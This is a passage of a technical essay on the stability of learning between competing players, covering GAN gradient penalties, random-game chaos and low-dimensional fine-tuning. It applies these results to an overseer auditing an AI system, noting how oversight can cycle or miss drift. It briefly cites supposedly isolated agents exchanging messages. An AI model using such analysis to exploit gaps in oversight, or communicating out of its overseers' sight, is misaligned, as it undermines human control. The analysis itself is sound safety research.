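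Derivatives are easier to define for the weights than for the text, because tokens are discrete and can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. *GenCtrl* (2026) proves that a deterministic language model with a finite set of possible interventions can reach only a finite number of outputs after a given number of tokens. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a small change in the scores has no effect until a different token scores highest, and then the whole continuation may change.

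The weights are continuous, and if the model samples its tokens at random, the expected reward varies smoothly with the weights. Developers estimate the slopes of the expected reward from samples at every training step, and researchers have measured eigenvalues of the game Jacobian in trained networks that compete with each other. The overseer's reactions are harder to measure. A company could copy the paired trials of Chasnov and colleagues by deploying two slightly different versions of a model and comparing how reviewers respond, but each comparison measures the reaction to only one kind of change.

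When tasks are long, even a correct derivative may be accurate only for very small changes. If an agent has to get 100 steps right and each step succeeds with a probability of 0.99, it finishes without an error 37% of the time. If the probability per step falls to 0.98, the true figure is 13%, but the linear prediction is slightly below zero, which is impossible. An audit rule based on the measured effect of a 0.1-percentage-point change would need separate testing before anyone used it for a one-point change.

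## Local stability measured in large networks: generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-documented case in which researchers analysed a game with one parameter per player, derived a remedy from it, and tested both the analysis and the remedy in large networks. GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, are mainly used to produce realistic images. The generator network turns random numbers into an image. A second network, called the discriminator or critic, scores each image and learns to score generated images higher than real ones, though many papers use the opposite sign. The generator learns to lower its own images' scores.

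The original game is zero-sum. If both networks can represent any function, the only Nash equilibrium is a generator that exactly reproduces the distribution of real images and a discriminator that gives every image a score of zero, because it can't distinguish generated images from real ones.

### One parameter on each side

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this game to two numbers. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives any input x the score ψ·x. Apart from a constant, the generator's cost is f(ψθ) and the discriminator's is −f(ψθ), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). The slopes are

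generator: ψ / (1 + e^(ψθ))  
discriminator: −θ / (1 + e^(ψθ))

Both slopes are zero only at θ = ψ = 0. The generator's slope times θ and the discriminator's slope times ψ cancel, so with very small steps θ² + ψ² stays constant and the two parameters circle the equilibrium forever. When the generator is off target, the discriminator's score tilts more and more steeply and pushes the generator back. The tilt is steepest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side.

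The game Jacobian at the equilibrium is [[0, ½], [−½, 0]], with eigenvalues ±½i. These are purely imaginary, as in the audit game of Agarwal and colleagues, so simultaneous steps of any finite size again spiral outward.

The zero in the lower right corner is the cause. When θ = 0, the discriminator's cost is the same for every ψ, so nothing brings its tilt back to zero. A gradient penalty supplies the missing force by charging the discriminator for the squared slope of its score with respect to the input. Here that slope is ψ, so the penalty adds (γ/2)·ψ² to the discriminator's cost. The Jacobian becomes [[0, ½], [−½, γ]], with eigenvalues

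γ/2 ± ½·√(γ² − 1)

For any positive γ, both eigenvalues have a positive real part, and play converges if the steps are small enough. At γ = 0.1, play still circles as it converges, and the step size must stay below 0.4. At γ = 1, the rotation disappears and the step-size limit rises to 4. At γ = 10, the limit drops to 0.2, and play converges along the slower of the two directions at a twentieth of the rate at γ = 1.

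The circling depends on details of the model. If the discriminator's score is ψ·e^x instead of ψ·x, play converges without any penalty, because the Jacobian is the same as with a penalty of γ = ½. Mescheder and colleagues noted in 2017 that practitioners tend to give the generator a different cost from the zero-sum one. In the one-parameter game, this "non-saturating" cost leaves the eigenvalues at ±½i, but terms that the linear model omits now pull play inward very weakly. Play needs about 190 turns to halve a distance of 0.1, and about 19,000 to halve a distance of 0.01.

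### Why images might behave like a single point

Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training is locally stable without a penalty if the real and generated data are spread over the whole space of possible inputs. Photographs don't fill that space, since most arrays of pixels look like noise, and natural images probably occupy something closer to a thin surface. Mescheder and colleagues argued in 2018 that this recreates the one-parameter problem. Even when the generator already produces the right images, the discriminator's score can slope steeply at right angles to the surface without increasing the discriminator's loss, and that slope pushes the generator off the surface.

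If the data have a little thickness, the eigenvalues should have a positive but very small real part. Mescheder and colleagues observed this in 2017 in a GAN with four hidden layers of 16 units per network, trained on points in eight tight clusters around a circle. Most eigenvalues near the equilibrium were very close to the imaginary axis, and simultaneous gradient play was still jumping between clusters after 20,000 steps. Adding a training term that penalizes both players for the squared length of their combined gradient moved the eigenvalues away from the axis, and the same networks converged smoothly.

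The 2018 paper extends the gradient penalty to general networks in two versions: R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope at real images, and R2 penalizes it at generated ones. It proves that with either penalty, training that starts close enough to an equilibrium converges exponentially fast at small learning rates. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. Because many settings of the weights produce the same function, the equilibria form a surface, and the theorem guarantees convergence to that surface but not to a particular point on it.

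### The penalty on image networks

Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that either R1 or R2 stabilized training, which was otherwise unstable. They then trained a single GAN at 128 × 128 pixels on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much more varied set. Without a penalty, training soon led to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. With R1, the GAN trained stably for 500,000 steps and produced convincing images of every class. R1 also worked for faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

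These results are better evidence for the remedy than for the explanation. The one-parameter game predicts circling, which is a different failure from mode collapse. The paper acknowledges that no measure reliably detects a failure to converge in high dimensions, so "stable" here means that image quality did not deteriorate.

WGAN-GP, a popular method, penalizes the discriminator's slope for differing from 1 instead of from 0. It never converges in the one-parameter game, but it did well on CIFAR-10. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may circle so close to the equilibrium that the images are no worse, or that it may settle at another kind of stable point that the one-parameter discriminator is too simple to have. For this method at least, failure in the small game did not predict failure in the large one.

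### Stable points that are not equilibria

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) computed eigenvalues in trained GANs to find out where training ends. The full game Jacobian is too large to store, but software can multiply it by a vector without writing it out, and repeated multiplication yields the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. They tested the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP on three datasets: 10,000 numbers drawn from two bell curves, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and CIFAR-10. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 100 units to a ResNet, a deep image network that was close to the best at the time.

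At the best-performing point of each run, they measured the length of the combined gradient and the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian. They also measured the eigenvalues of each player's own block of the Jacobian, which show whether that player is at a minimum of its own loss.

The gradients were small, so training had ended near critical points, and in most runs the computed eigenvalues of the game Jacobian had positive real parts. Many also had large imaginary parts, so the rotation seen in the one-parameter game does occur in networks trained on real images. The team also checked for rotation by measuring the angle between the combined gradient and the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. In a game that only rotates, the gradient is perpendicular to this line except close to the final weights, where the two briefly align. The trained GANs showed this alignment near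 the end of the line, but a single network minimizing a single cost did not.

But the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum, so moving in some directions would have lowered the loss if the discriminator had stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. The image scores were still good, and Berard and colleagues question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium. Some runs ended at points with unstable eigenvalues and performed about as well.

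The evidence that these points are not Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative eigenvalue in a player's own block is enough to rule out a Nash equilibrium. Stability requires every eigenvalue of the game Jacobian to have a positive real part, but the team computed only the largest eigenvalues, from a subset of the data. Using this Jacobian to test stability also assumes that both players learn at the same rate, which they did not in several runs.

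A three-number game from the same paper shows how a player can rest on a saddle. The generator controls two numbers and the discriminator one, and the game Jacobian at the critical point is

[[−1, 0, −1], [0, 2, −2], [5, 4, 0]]

The −1 in the top left means that the generator's loss curves downward in its first parameter. The point is still stable because the eigenvalues, about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, all have positive real parts. When the generator starts to move in the direction that lowers its loss, the discriminator responds, and moving in that direction now raises the loss. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays at the centre of a saddle because the saddle spins.

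In this game, the resting point is stable only if the discriminator learns at more than 2/11 of the generator's rate, or about 18%. If the discriminator stops learning, the generator moves away from the point. By contrast, a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable at every ratio of learning rates if both players' costs curve strictly upward there. The two kinds of resting point may therefore produce images of the same quality but behave differently as soon as one player slows down.

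### Gradient penalties since 2025

The 2019 measurements come from networks that are small by current standards, and other image generators have since replaced GANs for most uses. Work on adversarial training continues because a GAN produces an image in one pass, while most diffusion models, the main alternative, refine each image over many steps.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combines the R1 and R2 penalties with a "relativistic" cost, which scores each generated image relative to a real one and so discourages the generator from leaving out whole categories. The paper proves that the relativistic game does not always converge without a penalty, but is locally stable with either R1 or R2, under assumptions like those in the 2018 work.

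In their experiment, a local stability guarantee did not prevent divergence. On StackedMNIST, a dataset with exactly 1,000 kinds of image, training with R1 alone diverged quickly with either loss. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 made no difference for the relativistic loss. Training was stable with R1 and R2 together. The relativistic loss then covered all 1,000 kinds of image, but the classic loss covered only 693, so a GAN can train stably and still leave out much of the data.

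Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the starting point. Early in training the generated images look nothing like the real ones, so a penalty at real images barely restrains the discriminator at generated ones, and its slope there explodes. The theorem covers only training that starts near an equilibrium. The one-parameter game could not have revealed this problem, because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere, which makes R1 and R2 identical.

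With both penalties, the team could remove most of the tricks that earlier GANs had relied on, and they also modernised the networks. On a standard dataset of faces, the new model had a Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The team had not yet tested it on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

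Others have since used the penalties in larger models, usually in an approximate form that takes less computation. *SeedVR2* (2025), a video restoration model, and *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) both penalize the discriminator at real and generated data. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) did the same in a GAN with a 602-million-parameter generator, and reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Even with the penalties, training often diverged when Hyun and colleagues enlarged the networks and changed nothing else. In a wider network, one step at the same learning rate changes the output more, so both players in effect move faster. They fixed this by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width.

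A slower failure appears in long runs. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter text-to-image generator against a critic that received images through a fixed random mixture of features. Even with an R1 penalty, the images improved quickly, then oscillated in quality and slowly got worse. Meanwhile the critic looked settled, separating real from generated images by a large, nearly constant margin. When the team swapped in a new random mixture without retraining the critic, the margin fell from about 5 to about 0. They concluded that the two networks had adapted to each other through that particular mixture. Redrawing the mixture every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, and penalizing each of the critic's many scores instead of their average lowered it to 11.03. They still describe the balance of the two-player game as unsettled.

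Other recent papers also report that the problem remains. In *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026), an older adversarial baseline began to diverge after about 1.3 million steps. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

### From image networks to oversight

Play between large networks rotates, as it does in the one-parameter game, and the remedy derived from that game is still in use eight years later. The game's prediction about where training ends did not hold, since the generators that Berard and colleagues measured were not at a Nash equilibrium. The penalty strength did not carry over either. The best value in the game is 1, but Mescheder and colleagues used 10 on CIFAR-10, and *SeedVR2* uses 1,000 for its approximate penalties, which are on a different scale.

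An overseer and an AI system differ from a discriminator and a generator in ways that affect each of these results. One difference is that their interests are partly shared. In a zero-sum game the coupling between the players only rotates play, so any positive penalty is enough in the one-parameter GAN. In the game of checks and caution with a = 2 and b = −2, the coupling pushes play away from the equilibrium. If we add (γ/2)·h² to the overseer's cost, the determinant of the Jacobian is γ − 3, so a penalty with γ below 3 does not change the outcome. The overseer's reluctance to depart from its usual level of checking would have to more than quadruple, and calculating that threshold requires knowing both coupling strengths. GANs with the non-saturating cost are not exactly zero-sum, but their two networks are still trained to push the score in opposite directions.

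The gradient penalty also relies on the discriminator giving every image the same score once GAN training has succeeded, so pushing its slope toward zero moves it toward the right answer. An overseer, however, has to keep scoring good and bad behaviour differently for as long as the system runs. Some smoothing of its scores might still stabilize training, but too much would remove the signal that the AI system is supposed to learn from.

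Finally, developers judge a GAN by its images and usually discard the discriminator after training, so it does not matter to them that the generator could have lowered its loss against a fixed discriminator. A deployed AI system, however, may keep learning while its overseer's budget shrinks or its overseer's audit rules stay the same for a year. If the system had converged to a saddle point of its own loss that was stable only because the overseer reacted quickly, its policy could start to change again without any change in how it is trained.

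## Size: why games with many options or players are often unstable

The GAN experiments compared one small game with particular large networks. Other researchers study the effect of size alone. They usually choose a large system's parameters at random, hold them fixed, and check how often the system settles.

### May's criterion

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether large ecosystems are more stable than small ones. He considered *n* populations near an equilibrium, each of which would return to it at rate 1 if left alone. One population affects another with probability C (the connectance), and the strength of each effect is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When *n* is large, the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

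σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. With σ = 0.1 and C = 1, the limit is about 100 populations. If only a tenth of the possible links exist, it is about 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to a game Jacobian with ones on its diagonal and random numbers elsewhere. According to Allesina and Tang (2012), the eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a circle of radius σ√(nC), whose centre depends on the self-damping. For gradient play the centre is at 1, so the circle crosses into the unstable half of the plane when its radius exceeds 1. Even though each coupling is weak, a large random matrix has some direction in which many of them reinforce one another. *The stability of large random matrices and their products* gives counter-examples to May's original claim, so the criterion needs conditions on how the random numbers are drawn.

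Stability depends on the pattern of the couplings as well as their number. If the effect of *i* on *j* is always the exact opposite of the effect of *j* on *i*, every eigenvalue has a real part of 1 and the system is stable at any size. If the two effects are always equal, the limit in the example falls from 100 populations to 25. May also pointed to simulations of 12 populations with 15% connectance, which were almost never stable. When the same average number of links was confined to three separate groups of four populations, 35% of the simulated systems were stable.

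### Two players with fifty moves

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) applied this approach to games. Two players each had 50 possible moves, and a strategy gave the probability of playing each move. The payoffs came from a normal distribution, and Γ was the correlation between the two players' payoffs for the same pair of moves. Γ is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated and 1 if the players always get the same payoff. Galla and Farmer studied only the range from −1 to 0, which they considered more realistic.

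The players learned by a version of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists have fitted to human behaviour in experiments. Each player keeps a score for every move:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + expected payoff of the move against the opponent's current strategy

The player then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). The memory loss α determines how quickly the player forgets old payoffs, and β determines how strongly it favours moves with high scores.

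Play tended to converge when the game was close to zero-sum and players had short memories. With unrelated payoffs and long memories, play usually ended in a cycle or in chaos, where tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible. The chaos often involved many of the 98 free probabilities at once. In one such run, a move's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts of heavy use. The highest-dimensional chaos occurred at Γ ≈ −0.6 with almost no memory loss, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why.

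They care about the dimension because an observant player could learn to predict and exploit a simple cycle, but couldn't realistically gather enough data to predict high-dimensional chaos. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm. Their simulations can't establish this because both players always used the same family of rules.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested six learning rules, some of them closely related. They started from a much simpler process in which the players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move. This process either stops at a Nash equilibrium or repeats a loop. In 1,000 random games with 20 moves, the relative size of the loops explained more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. Loops are also common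 in competitive games. With 10 moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no loops.

In large games, stability under the scoring rule depends on both Γ and the ratio α/β. Galla and Farmer cite experiments with people that suggest a ratio of about 0.03, which is well inside the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. But the estimates varied widely, and the participants had only a few moves to choose from.

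A high α/β ratio makes play settle because the players hardly react to differences in payoff. At a resting point, a move's probability is proportional to exp(payoff × β/α), so when α/β is large, all the moves are almost equally likely, even if some have much higher payoffs. The resting point is generally not a Nash equilibrium.

### More than two players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to *p* players. If payoffs are unrelated and the number of moves is very large, learning settles at a unique point only if

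α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.72. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. Larger stakes do not explain the increase, because the model scales payoffs so that the typical difference between two moves stays the same when everyone plays at random. What changes is that each player now has *p* − 1 opponents whose adjustments can alter which move is best. Their independent influences add up as a square root, as in May's criterion.

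Sanders and colleagues also found that zero-sum games lose their special stability when a third player joins. Any memory loss is enough to make a large random zero-sum game settle when it has two players, but with three or more, chaos occurs over a range of α/β. This is less surprising given that any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a bystander who has no influence and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The original players behave exactly as before, so the unstable game of checks and caution, with a = 2 and b = −2, would be just as unstable after this change.

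The evidence about games with many players comes mostly from calculation. A game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion payoffs, so the simulations stopped at five players with four moves each. The calculated boundary of the unstable region was less accurate for those five-player games than for two players with 50 moves each, but the region did grow as players were added.

Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, studied many players with only two actions each. In every round, each player picks one action and uses it in separate two-player games against everyone else. The name comes from a model of magnets in which many atoms, each pointing up or down, pull on one another with random strengths. If no player has a built-in preference for either action, learning is unstable when

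α/β < (1 + Γ)σ/2

where σ measures the overall size of the payoffs and Γ is again the correlation. With σ = 1 and Γ = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. In simulations of 100 players, play settled at a ratio of 0.3 and kept fluctuating at 0.1.

This result is another case of May's criterion. A player's lean is the probability of one action minus the probability of the other. When all leans are small, each decays at a rate of 2α/β while the other players' leans affect it with random strength. Substituting this decay rate and the correlation Γ into the circle argument gives the same threshold.

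The number of players doesn't appear in the formula because Chan and Galla make each opponent's influence proportional to 1/√(N − 1), so it shrinks as the number of players, N, grows. If each opponent's influence stayed the same, a hundred times as many opponents would require ten times as much memory loss for stability. Whether a larger group is less stable therefore depends on how influence per player changes with group size, and a random model can't show how it changes in a real group.

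Below the threshold, competitive games usually keep fluctuating, while games with positively correlated payoffs mostly settle at one of many resting points. Above it, all players in the unbiased game end up choosing at random and learn nothing about the game. Giving players random preferences for one action or the other makes learning more stable. A player who chooses one action 90% of the time has a lean of 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) and responds to other players' changes only 1 − 0.8² = 36% as strongly as a player with no preference. This flatter response helps stability by dampening the players' reactions to one another, whereas the similar flattening of a language model's softmax function weakened the convergence guarantee for neural networks.

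### Disorder in small games

Learning can fail to converge even when players have few options. In linear-quadratic games, four parameters were enough for a limit cycle. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) examined games with two players and two moves each. Learning converged if a player had a clearly better move or if both gained from coordinating. It often failed to converge in games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always has a reason to switch. When players adapted quickly, learning in these games produced cycles or low-dimensional chaos.

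The audit game of Agarwal and colleagues has this structure, so that kind of oversight can cycle even with few options. Two probabilities can cycle forever when they change continuously, but they can behave chaotically only when they change in finite steps.

Learning in large steps can be chaotic even when players share interests. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied a large population choosing between two options, each of which becomes more costly as more people use it. In effect, all the players minimize the same convex function, so learning converges when the steps are small. Large steps can produce chaos if the two options' costs differ.

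If everyone learns at the same rate and starts alike, the share *x* choosing the first option changes in each round to

x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

where *b* is the equilibrium share and *a* combines the learning rate with the population's size. Near equilibrium, one round multiplies a deviation by 1 − a·b(1 − b), so the equilibrium is stable only while *a* is below 2/(b(1 − b)), or 8.3 for b = 0.6. Since *a* is proportional to the population's size, doubling the population has the same effect as doubling *a* through faster learning. Too many players then switch at once, overload the better option, and all switch back.

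Bielawski and colleagues prove that the average share over time converges to its equilibrium value even when the dynamics are chaotic, but the average cost is higher than at equilibrium. An overseer who checked only the quarterly average shares could therefore see the expected figures and miss both the fluctuations and the higher cost.

### Large games that settle

Whether a large random game has loops depends strongly on how the players' payoffs are related. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) analyses games in which two players with *n* options each take turns switching to their best reply. With independent or exactly opposed payoffs, the length of the longest loop typically grows in proportion to √*n*. With identical payoffs there are no loops, because each switch raises both players' payoffs. Play instead stops at one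 of about *n*/2 equilibria, or roughly 500 if each player has 1,000 options, and all but one of these are worse for both players than the best outcome.

Karelas and colleagues also cite a result on partly shared interests. If each outcome gives the players the same payoff with some fixed probability, however small, and independent payoffs otherwise, best replies almost always lead to an equilibrium when there are enough options. This is compatible with the instability of the game of checks and caution at b = −2, where interests are also partly shared. If both players' choices in that game have to stay between −1 and 1, play moves away from the middle and stops at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which are both Nash equilibria. As with the two players who shared the work of correcting errors, one equilibrium is unstable but play settles at another.

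The main evidence against a general link between size and instability comes from *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls a game connected if a path of best replies leads from every non-equilibrium combination of choices to every pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomizes. Among random games with a pure Nash equilibrium, the share that are connected approaches zero for two players, 98.7% for three and 99.998% for four as the number of options grows. Together with the earlier *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), which covers many players with relatively few options, this implies that the share approaches 100% as players are added, however many options they have.

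These theorems are consistent with the results of Sanders and colleagues because they assume different player behavior. In a connected game, players who randomly either switch to a best reply or stay put will eventually reach an equilibrium and remain there. In the model of Sanders and colleagues, players adjust their probabilities smoothly and deterministically, so they can circle the same region forever. Reaching an equilibrium may also take a very long time, because ten players with ten options each have ten billion combinations of choices, and the theorems don't limit how long the search takes. The theorems also exclude games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37% of large random games with independent payoffs.

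The two-player case is the relevant one for one overseer and one AI system. Johnston and colleagues cite a proof that, in almost all two-player games with many options and a pure equilibrium, the players can reach an equilibrium if they may switch to any better option instead of always taking the best. An overseer who tries modest improvements may therefore avoid a loop that would trap one who always optimises fully against the latest model, although this proof, too, is about random games.

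### Training runs as random games

Galla and Farmer's results can fail to predict how learning will behave in a particular two-player game. They argue that the results apply to any such game because its payoffs are a possible draw from their random distribution, but a possible draw need not be typical. For example, rearranging the payoff pairs of a random game can give each player a move that is best whatever the other does. Γ stays the same because the pairs are the same, yet players with long memories now settle on those two moves instead of fluctuating.

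Payoffs in AI training have a lot of structure. Developers choose the rewards, similar answers usually earn similar rewards, and an overseer and a model both gain from many of the same outcomes. Developers also tend to abandon set-ups that diverge, so the ones that remain in use are not a random sample. Pangallo and colleagues draw a parallel with ecology. May's random model ecosystems are unstable when large, but many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists have spent decades asking what makes the real ones different. Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether games that people design are also exceptions.

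The learning rule is easier to relate to training than the payoffs are. With a common form of the penalty for diverging from the original model, the best policy weights each response's original probability by exp(reward / penalty strength). The resting point of the scoring rule has the same form, with α/β in place of the penalty strength. A stronger penalty should therefore make mutual adjustment more stable, but also make the model respond less to what its overseer rewards. The specific thresholds, such as 1.65, apply only to random payoffs of a particular size.

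Deployments often have more than two players. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages. How far the many-player results apply to a group of agents depends on whether the agents learn, and whether they learn separately. Copies of one network with fixed weights can influence each other through what they write, but their policies don't change. If a developer then trains the shared network on their combined experience, all the copies change in the same way, so the group is more like one player than a thousand. Several companies that each retrain a model in response to the others' models are closer to what Sanders and colleagues studied.

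### Weights are neither moves nor players

*n* means something different in each of these formulas, so it cannot simply be replaced by the number of a model's weights. For Galla and Farmer, size is the number of moves, each with its own independent payoffs. A network with seven billion weights that answers one yes-or-no question has two moves. If it writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, far more than it has weights, so it cannot adjust their probabilities independently.

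In May's criterion, every variable can affect every other in unrelated ways, which in a game would mean one player per variable. The weights of a single network all descend the same cost. To see what this changes, suppose that the overseer still controls one number, the AI controls *n* weights, and every variable has a restoring force of 1. Weight *i* affects the overseer's slope with strength aᵢ, and the overseer affects that weight's slope with strength −bᵢ. All but two eigenvalues are then exactly 1, and the other two are

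1 ± √(−(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ))

The sum plays the same role as the product *ab* in the two-number game, so play is stable exactly when the sum is above −1. If all the strengths are random with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.01·√n. At 100 weights, May's limit for a fully connected system, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the sum would have to fall ten standard deviations below zero for play to become unstable. With a million weights, the probability of instability is about 46%, and it never exceeds one half, however many weights there are.

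Size therefore still matters in this example, but only because each added weight increases the total coupling. Real weights also interact through the network's nonconvex loss, which this calculation leaves out. If fine-tuning uses only a few effective dimensions, as some researchers claim, the number of weights is an even poorer guide to stability.

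## The argument from the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

If training changes only a few combinations of a network's weights, the total number of weights hardly matters. This suggests an argument for applying small games to large models after all:

1. Fine-tuning moves a pretrained model in only a few effective directions.
2. The model and its overseer play their game in those directions.
3. The game is therefore small, and results about small games apply to it.

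The evidence for the first premise is good, but it supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. The second premise depends on how developers choose to train. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs further assumptions about the game Jacobian.

### How few numbers are enough

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of free parameters with which training reaches a set share, usually 90%, of full performance on a task. Li and colleagues proposed the measure in 2018. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to pretrained language models. They wrote the weights as

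θ = θ₀ + P·v

Here θ₀ denotes the pretrained weights, v is a short list of *d* numbers that starts at zero, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Only v changes during training. They trained with many values of *d* between 10 and 10,000 and looked for the smallest that reached the 90% mark.

With 207 parameters, RoBERTa-Large, a model with about 355 million weights, could judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with about 3,700 training examples. A similar task about pairs of questions, with 363,000 examples, needed 774 parameters. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second. Across many models, larger ones tended to need fewer parameters, and the number also fell as pretraining went on.

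The 90% mark is easier to reach than it sounds because it is a share of full fine-tuning's accuracy rather than its improvement over guessing. If full fine-tuning gets 90% on a two-way choice, the mark is 81%. Guessing gets 50%, so the restricted model has to gain 31 of the 40 points that full fine-tuning gains over guessing, or 78%.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the two directions in which each frozen weight matrix acts most strongly and trains a short vector that sets how the matrix recombines them. All the layers can share one vector, and the smallest version trains only one parameter.

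Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, solved 91% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K test after reinforcement learning on only 13 parameters (26 bytes). With 120 parameters, it solved 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The paper gives two different scores for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 91% comes from the 13 parameters. The text gives 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. The results table, which takes its baselines from another paper, gives 88.2%, which would make the gain about 3 points. The table lists 76% as the score of a smaller model.

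On six harder sets of maths problems, the same model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 parameters trained and 55.2% with all weights trained, so training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the full gain. A model with three billion weights achieved only 29% of its full gain with 16 parameters trained.

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the smaller amount of information the model has to absorb. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. A worked solution carries far more, and nothing in it marks which parts matter, so the model has to learn its wording along with its method. The number of effective directions may therefore depend on the form of the overseer's corrections. If the ratio from these maths tests held elsewhere, an overseer might need to adjust only a dozen parameters when scoring answers, but thousands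 when writing example answers.

These tests cover only mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to programming, general knowledge and database queries, and kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA. But they first trained a teacher model with many more free parameters and then trained the TinyLoRA model to imitate it. On maths, this gave about 10% more reward than training with TinyLoRA from the start. The update that produces a good policy can thus have few parameters even if the search for it used many more. Stability is a property of the search, so a small final update is not enough to support the argument.

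### Where ordinary training goes

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning moves in few directions. Suppose a model has three weights and every point on some plane is a good solution. A random line through the starting point almost surely crosses the plane, so training one parameter is enough to find a solution. Training all three weights may reach the plane at a different point. Because the projection P is random, the low values that Aghajanyan and colleagues found show that good solutions are plentiful, but not which ones full training finds or how it gets there.

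*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, compared with 6–15% after supervised training. Repeating two of the reinforcement-learning runs with the unchanged weights frozen produced almost the same models.

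An update that changes a small fraction of a model's weights can still have many dimensions. For example, a fifth of seven billion weights is 1.4 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates, the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts, and found it was above 99% of the maximum in the four models they list.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They split each update matrix into components, kept only the largest (a matrix of rank 1), and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. The resulting models had, on average, about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. The procedure did not work after supervised training or distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

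The two findings are compatible. Rank counts every component, however small, whereas Cai and colleagues tested which component matters for performance. Their result is the best evidence that full reinforcement learning really does act mainly in a few directions. It has three limits, though:

- They report a ratio of accuracies, which gives credit for problems that the model could already solve.
- "Rank 1" is not one parameter. It takes 8,191 numbers to specify a rank-1 matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, Morris and colleagues put the smallest ordinary LoRA at about three million parameters.
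- The dominant direction comes from a run that trained every weight, so nobody could have restricted training to it beforehand.

Cai and colleagues also found that the dominant component moves along a nearly straight path, so they could predict its later position from early checkpoints with an average error below 5%. But the reward rule stayed fixed throughout these runs, and Berard and colleagues found rotation in competing networks but not in a single network with a fixed loss function. The straight path is therefore weak evidence about training in which the overseer keeps revising the reward.

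### Gains from random rewards

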